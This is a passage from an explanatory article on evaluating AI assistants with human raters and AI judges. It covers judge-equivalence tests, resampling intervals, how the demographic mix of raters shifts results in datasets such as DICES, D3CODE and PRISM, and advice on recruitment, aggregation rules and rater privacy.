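Suppose the judge and clinician 1 do equally well on 60 of 100 answers, the judge does better on 15, and the clinician does better on 25. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 75% and the clinician 85%. Because judges are much cheaper, the test allows them to score lower by a set margin. The suggested margins are 20 percentage points against experts, 15 against trained raters and 10 against crowd workers. To succeed against clinician 1, the judge must be significantly less than 20 points behind. It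 is 10 points behind, with a standard error of about 6, so it narrowly fails (p = 0.06). With 200 answers and the same proportions, it would succeed (p = 0.01). The judge passes the whole test if it succeeds against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

Passing therefore doesn't mean the judge is as good as a clinician. In this example, it could pass while being clearly worse. A team that cares about dangerous answers should choose a smaller margin before seeing the results.

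Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. The exception, a set of expert comparisons between two assistants' conversations, is the dataset closest to the health team's task. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

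The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human ratings per item, which can come from any raters. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by up to a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the judge has to stay above 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the draws.

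In simulations with known right answers and 200 items, 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the raters passed the test, as did under 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the better judges passed. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 real datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompting method. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because most models had several attempts. Results depended most on the task. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating persuasiveness.

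One image dataset had known labels, which allowed a direct check. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Both tests treat the human raters as correct, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge shares with them. A pass also means little when the raters hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. A judge can also pass overall but fail for some groups of people. On ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed for the raters as a whole, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

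A judge could also pass on single-item agreement and still favour B by 5 points, like the one in the correction example, which would make a tie look like a win for B. The health team would do better to keep collecting a few hundred human ratings and use them to correct the judge than to replace its raters.

If an evaluation does use a model as a judge, the instructions can be simple. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work, using student essays, biology questions, DNA-ordering tasks and responses to harmful requests. Giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt worked best, with errors 9 to 25 percentage points lower than baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or having software rewrite the prompt, generally did worse.

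The single prompt also matched or beat people without expertise in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison used just three people for the essays, three for the biology questions, and models from the GPT-4.1 generation. It doesn't show that a judge could replace the health team's clinicians.

### What to report

A team can spare others the missing information that hampered Belz and colleagues by saving the following as it works:

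| What to publish | Why others need it |
| --- | --- |
| The exact question, rubric, calibration examples and a copy of the rating form | Small changes in wording can change what raters judge |
| All prompts and responses, how the team chose them, and the model versions and settings | Another team can rate the same items |
| How the team recruited, trained, paid and tested raters, and whom it removed and why | Others can find similar raters and check whether removals changed the result |
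| Every single rating, with codes for the rater and item, the order of the answers and the time taken | Others can combine the ratings differently |
| The rules for ties, voting and adjudication, and whether the team set them in advance | B's lead can depend on these rules |
| For an AI judge, its version, prompt and settings, with results before and after correction | Readers can see how much of the result comes from the judge |
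| Percent agreement, a chance-corrected measure and the table of counts | Each can mislead without the others |

The team should also publish an interval that reflects the choice of both raters and items. Suppose 20 raters each judge the same 50 questions, and B wins 55% of the 1,000 ratings. The team can calculate the interval by resampling:

1. Draw 20 raters at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
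2. Draw 50 questions in the same way.
3. Calculate B's win rate from the ratings that these raters gave to these questions. If a rater appears twice and a question three times, that rating counts six times.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

With the variances from the previous section's example, the choice of what to resample makes a large difference:

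| What the team resamples | 95% interval for B's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single ratings, as if 1,000 people had judged 1,000 questions | 52% to 58% |
| Questions only | 47% to 63% |
| Raters and questions | 45% to 65% |

The first interval makes B look clearly better, while the last includes a tie. The last interval is slightly too wide because resampling in both directions counts some of the random error more than once, but ignoring the raters is a much bigger mistake.

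The team has to rerun any step that uses the ratings in each draw, such as correcting an AI judge or estimating raters' accuracy with Dawid–Skene. Otherwise, the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the correction or the weights. Others can check the interval only if the published ratings include rater codes. Omar and colleagues note that many existing datasets omit them.

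## How the mix of raters changes the result

Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a response harmful. If 30% of the raters come from the first group and 70% from the second, 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32% of the ratings will be "harmful". If the pool is split evenly, the figure is 40%, although the response has not changed. The change in the result equals the gap between the groups times the change in the first group's share, here 40 × 0.2 = 8 points.

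The mix of raters affects the health team's comparison only if the groups differ in which version they prefer. If older raters are equally strict about both versions, both scores fall and the difference stays the same. Suppose instead that B wins 65% of comparisons among people under 40 and 40% among everyone else. B then loses with 47.5% when people under 40 make up 30% of the raters, and wins with 52.5% when they make up half. If the pool doesn't resemble the assistant's users, hiring more people from it makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

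### DICES, D3CODE and PRISM

Three large datasets record enough about their raters to measure gaps between groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had the same 123 people in the US rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Because every rater rated all 350 conversations, a gap between groups cannot be due to the groups seeing different conversations.

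*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce roughly four gaps that large among 350 conversations. A single example is therefore weak evidence, although the history of lynching is a good reason to believe this gap is real.

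For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. Each person rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, and every comment had at least three raters from each of eight world regions. The researchers chose many of the comments because they were likely to divide people. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

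Raters agreed slightly more with people in their own region than with people elsewhere, but agreement was low in both cases. Agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between one region and the rest. On some comments the regional majorities disagreed. For example, most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a remark about transgender athletes offensive, while most in the other four regions did not. These splits are less informative than the agreement scores, because with so few raters per region they can easily arise by chance. If everyone in the world had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the regions would split four against four 27% of the time.

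In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics they chose themselves, and scored the responses from 1 to 100. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be noise, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

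Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each picked a favourite model for everyone. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative panels of 100 Americans. Panels of 100 White Americans picked slightly better models for the population on average than representative panels did, but worse ones for people who were not White. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others. PRISM dates from late 2023, so its model rankings are obsolete.

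### Newer work on countries and communities

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. For each everyday prompt, people chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a panel that included several countries but didn't reflect the range of people in each would miss much of the variation.

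The models varied far less. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Even a diverse panel cannot show a preference for something that none of the responses offers. If someone tells the health assistant that they are grieving, and both A and B offer secular comfort, the team will not learn that some users wanted religious comfort unless it adds a response that offers it.

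In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) tested whether people read posts from their own community differently. The 321 American raters made 9,587 judgements of 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. They judged whether the author was distressed and, if so, whether the author wanted support. The researchers aimed to have each post judged by four members of the community it came from and four outsiders.

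Insiders and outsiders saw distress at nearly the same rate (77.2% and 77.1% of the time). Insiders were slightly more likely to match their community's combined verdict on distress (82.3% against 80.5%; odds ratio 1.18, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.39). They had no such advantage in recognising requests for support.

These differences are small partly because of how the researchers chose the posts. They found four-fifths of them with keywords and an AI filter, which favoured obvious signs of distress. In the 240 posts they drew at random, the groups differed more. Fathers saw distress in fathers' posts more often than outsiders did, with an odds ratio of 7.34, though the interval runs from 2.43 to 22.23. Outsiders thought veterans were asking for support 86.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for veterans themselves. That difference was not quite significant after correction for testing six communities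 (p = 0.055). If the health team chooses only clear-cut questions, it may likewise conclude that its users all think alike.

The study cannot show that identity caused the differences, because insiders had context that outsiders lacked. Insiders knew which forum a post came from, and those who didn't know the forum spent 5 to 10 minutes browsing it. Regular users of a forum did barely better than newcomers (82.6% against 82.1%), so long familiarity is unlikely to explain the differences, but shared identity, knowledge of the source, or both could. Giving the context to a random half of each group would separate the two effects.

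### Which questions divide groups

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place rating tasks on a scale from observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on people's experiences and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They expect disagreement about facts to usually come from mistakes, and disagreement about these judgements to reflect who the raters are.

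The datasets above support the second half of this claim, since they show group differences on safety, offence and preferred values. There is less evidence that groups hardly differ on factual errors and grammar, mainly because few researchers have looked. In PRISM's opening survey, people broadly agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. When asked whether a model should reflect their values, they gave an average score of 54, and their answers were almost twice as spread out. The survey measured what people care about, so it doesn't show whether they would spot the same errors.

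For medical accuracy, raters' knowledge probably matters much more than their age or ethnicity, because even a perfectly representative panel can miss a wrong dose. In DICES, a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe.

Raters' answers to some apparently factual questions depend on where they live. Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, found that raters often split on whether a picture showed a muffin, although few said they didn't know. They suggest that Americans may have pictured a sweet cake and British people a flat bread. A health evaluation has similar problems, since Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen and emergency numbers vary by country. Stating the user's country in each item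 should remove most of these problems. Raters who speak different dialects can also disagree about grammar.

### The dispute over demographics

Researchers who want broader pools argue that groups differ systematically and that a narrow pool imposes its norms on everyone else. In the lynching example, a majority vote of the Black raters would have marked the conversation unsafe, but a majority vote of the White raters would not have. Kirk and colleagues' panels show the same effect on the choice of a model.

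Sceptics reply that demographics explain little about individuals. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans had rated comments for toxicity. Adding each rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions, which were no better than when the researchers shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The paper also cites work by Biester and colleagues that found no significant differences between men and women on four language tasks.

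The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose two equally large groups call a response harmful 45% and 35% of the time. The overall rate is 40%, so a single rating has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The group averages lie 5 points either side of 40%, a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 1% of the total. Knowing a rater's group therefore barely helps predict that person's answer. Yet replacing one group with the other would move the result by 10 points, which could easily reverse a close comparison. Even with the 60% and 20% at the start of this section, group membership would explain only 17% of the variance.

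The mix of raters can still matter despite the sceptics' result, because the health team reports averages. The sceptics' test is also demanding, because Orlikowski and colleagues' model had already learned from an average of about 17 ratings by each person, and those ratings already reflected any effect of the rater's age.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they question quotas. Platforms make it easy to balance age and sex, but opinions may depend on other traits, such as religion, experience of illness or trust in doctors. A panel could match the census on age and sex and still consist almost entirely of people who trust doctors.

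### Separating groups, raters and items

A multilevel model estimates several sources of variation at once. For a rating of "unsafe", a simple version is:

log-odds of "unsafe" = baseline + group effect + rater effect + item effect

Suppose the baseline log-odds are −1, a probability of 27%. If the rater's group adds 0.4, the rater's strictness compared with the rest of the group adds 0.8, and the answer's worse-than-average quality adds 0.6, the log-odds rise to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. The model can separate these effects only if each group has several raters, each rater judges several items, and raters from different groups judge the same items. Researchers can add further terms, for example to let a group react more strongly to one kind of item.

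As in the earlier formula for B's lead, the rater effect stops 40 ratings by one strict older person from counting as the views of 40 older people. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with rater and item effects included. In the two they analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect on its own. An earlier study of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that adding the rater effect may explain the difference.

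The analysis did find that raters' traits mattered in combination with the text. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In D3CODE, how much a rater valued care for others was the only trait with a clear effect by itself in both halves of the data, and quotas by age or sex would not capture this moral attitude. But the method is designed to push small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some modest group differences. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets.

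Homan and colleagues applied multilevel models to DICES data from 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, including a larger part with raters in India. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of the two did. Among East Asian raters, women reported fewer unsafe conversations than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. Comparing all men with all women would partly cancel out these differences. Unsafe ratings also fell with age, according to the estimates, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

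A model with only rater and conversation effects accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. As in Orlikowski and colleagues' test, each rater's own effect already includes the influence of that rater's group, so the small gain doesn't show that groups hardly differ.

Differences between individual raters can be much larger than differences between the models being compared. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) had three people rate emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation and differences between models for 0.7%. Leaving out one rater changed which model ranked first in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last. If the study had used one rater from each of three countries, nobody could have told whether the differences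 between them were cultural or individual.

### Recruiting the right people

The health team should start by writing down whose judgement it wants. To measure satisfaction, it should probably ask the assistant's users. To find out whether an answer insults people with a particular condition, it may need to ask people who have that condition, even if they are a small share of users.

The team should then choose a few rater traits that could plausibly change the answer. Ratings of clarity might depend on a rater's age, whether they take regular medication, or whether they struggle with medical language. Asking about these traits directly is better than hoping a quota by sex will cover them.

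Recruiting to match takes effort, and even large projects miss their targets:

- Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They ended up with 49 raters from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.
- Davani and colleagues wanted at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older. In sub-Saharan Africa, 53 of 530 were.
- Kirk and colleagues could match samples to the census only in the UK and the US, the two countries where, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up project, such matching was feasible. Each sample had 300 people and still showed some skew.

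Weighting can correct an uneven pool, but it makes the result less precise. Suppose 40% of the assistant's users are over 60, but only 5 of the team's 50 raters are. To match the users, each older rater's average must count six times as much as a younger rater's. By the sum-of-squares rule for unequal workloads, the panel is then only as informative as 25 equally weighted raters. The ratings of just five people also have to represent 40% of the users.

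Quality checks can remove minority views, and they can also change the mix of raters. In DICES, they removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa, so dropping those answers removes a larger share of ratings from some regions. The team should count removals and "cannot judge" answers by group.

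### How many raters each group needs

The team should decide in advance which groups it will compare and how many raters each needs. With the variances from the earlier example, 50 raters and 1,000 comparisons, it could expect this:

| Number of groups | Raters per group | Standard error of the gap between two groups' win rates | Gap the team would detect 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
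| 2 | 25 | 4.4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 12 or 13 | 6.2 points | 17 points |
| 12 | about 4 | 10.8 points | 30 points |

The team's budget therefore allows one planned comparison between two groups. Only a large gap would show up, so finding none would not show that the groups agree.

An evaluation that compares groups of raters should report each group's result with an interval and test the difference between groups directly. One model's lead may be significant among younger raters but not among older ones, even if its win rate is nearly the same in both groups. Comparing many groups also produces false positives. Twelve groups make 66 pairs, and about three of those would differ at the 5% level by chance if no groups truly differed. To guard against this, Aquilina and colleagues first tested whether the communities differed at all, and interpreted individual communities only if they did.

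### Average, vote or limit

When groups disagree, the team has to decide how to combine them. Suppose 70% of users belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2, and satisfaction runs from 1 to 5:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction with A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average satisfaction with B | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Share who prefer B | 60% | 30% | 51% |

B narrowly wins a vote, but A has the higher average satisfaction because group 2 dislikes B more strongly than group 1 likes it. If the team sets a minimum average for every group, such as 3.5, B fails. If group 1 had given B a 4.4, B would also have won on average satisfaction, but it would still have failed the minimum.

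None of these rules is neutral. A vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and in an average, a large group's small gain can outweigh a small group's serious loss. A limit protects the worst-off group but can block a change that most users want, and with few raters a group may fall below the limit by chance. I would use the average for general satisfaction and add a limit for offence or distress, because a slightly better answer for one group does little to offset serious harm to another. The team should publish its rule before it sees the results. Medical errors need no such rule, because whether a dose is dangerous doesn't depend on how the groups vote.

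### Small groups, intersections and privacy

Splitting raters by several traits at once quickly makes the groups small. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters without a college education had about three times the odds of White raters of calling a conversation unsafe. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters in total, and the interval around that estimate ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds to far higher ones.

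A multilevel model can handle small groups more cautiously by pulling their estimates towards the overall average. Suppose strictness varies between raters in the same group with a standard deviation of 20 points, and between group averages with one of 5 points. If each person rates many items, a group of n raters gets a weight of:

5² / (5² + 20²/n)

If four raters from a small group say "unsafe" 50% of the time and the overall average is 30%, the group's own rate gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate is 34%. With 100 raters, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is 47%. This weighting avoids extreme estimates based on only four people, but it can also hide a real difference. If the team cares about a small group, it should recruit extra members and then weight them down to their true share in the overall result.

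Merging groups is the other common solution, but it can create a category that doesn't describe any real community. To protect anonymity, for example, Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into "Other", along with one person who had chosen that label and two who had declined to answer.

Small groups also make raters identifiable. Only one of the DICES raters was recorded as non-binary. If a dataset lists gender beside every rating, anyone who knows this person took part can look up all of their ratings. Davani and colleagues set no recruitment quota for non-binary people because disclosing that identity is unsafe in many countries, and they did not ask about sexual orientation.

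The health team should ask raters only about traits it plans to analyse, make every question optional, and store the answers separately from names and payment details. It can still publish individual ratings with rater codes, but should replace exact ages with broad ranges and leave out traits that only a few raters share. If a group is too small for statistics, the team can interview its members about the answers they disliked and report their reasons without rater codes.
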